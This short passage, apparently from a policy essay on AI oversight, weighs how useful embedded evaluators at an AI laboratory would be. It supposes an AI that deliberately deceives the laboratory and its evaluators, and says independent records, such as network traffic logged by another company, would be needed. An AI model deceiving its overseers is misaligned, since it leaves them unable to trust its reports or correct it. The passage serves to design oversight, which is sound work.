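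Embedded evaluators would be most effective against a laboratory that is slow to notice or admit what its agents have done, and less effective against an AI that is deliberately deceiving the laboratory, because it could try to deceive them too. If the evaluators read the same logs as the staff and summarise them with the same model, they add very little independent evidence. They would need records that the agents can't reach, such as network traffic logged by another company, and enough time to compare them with the reports from the laboratory's own systems.
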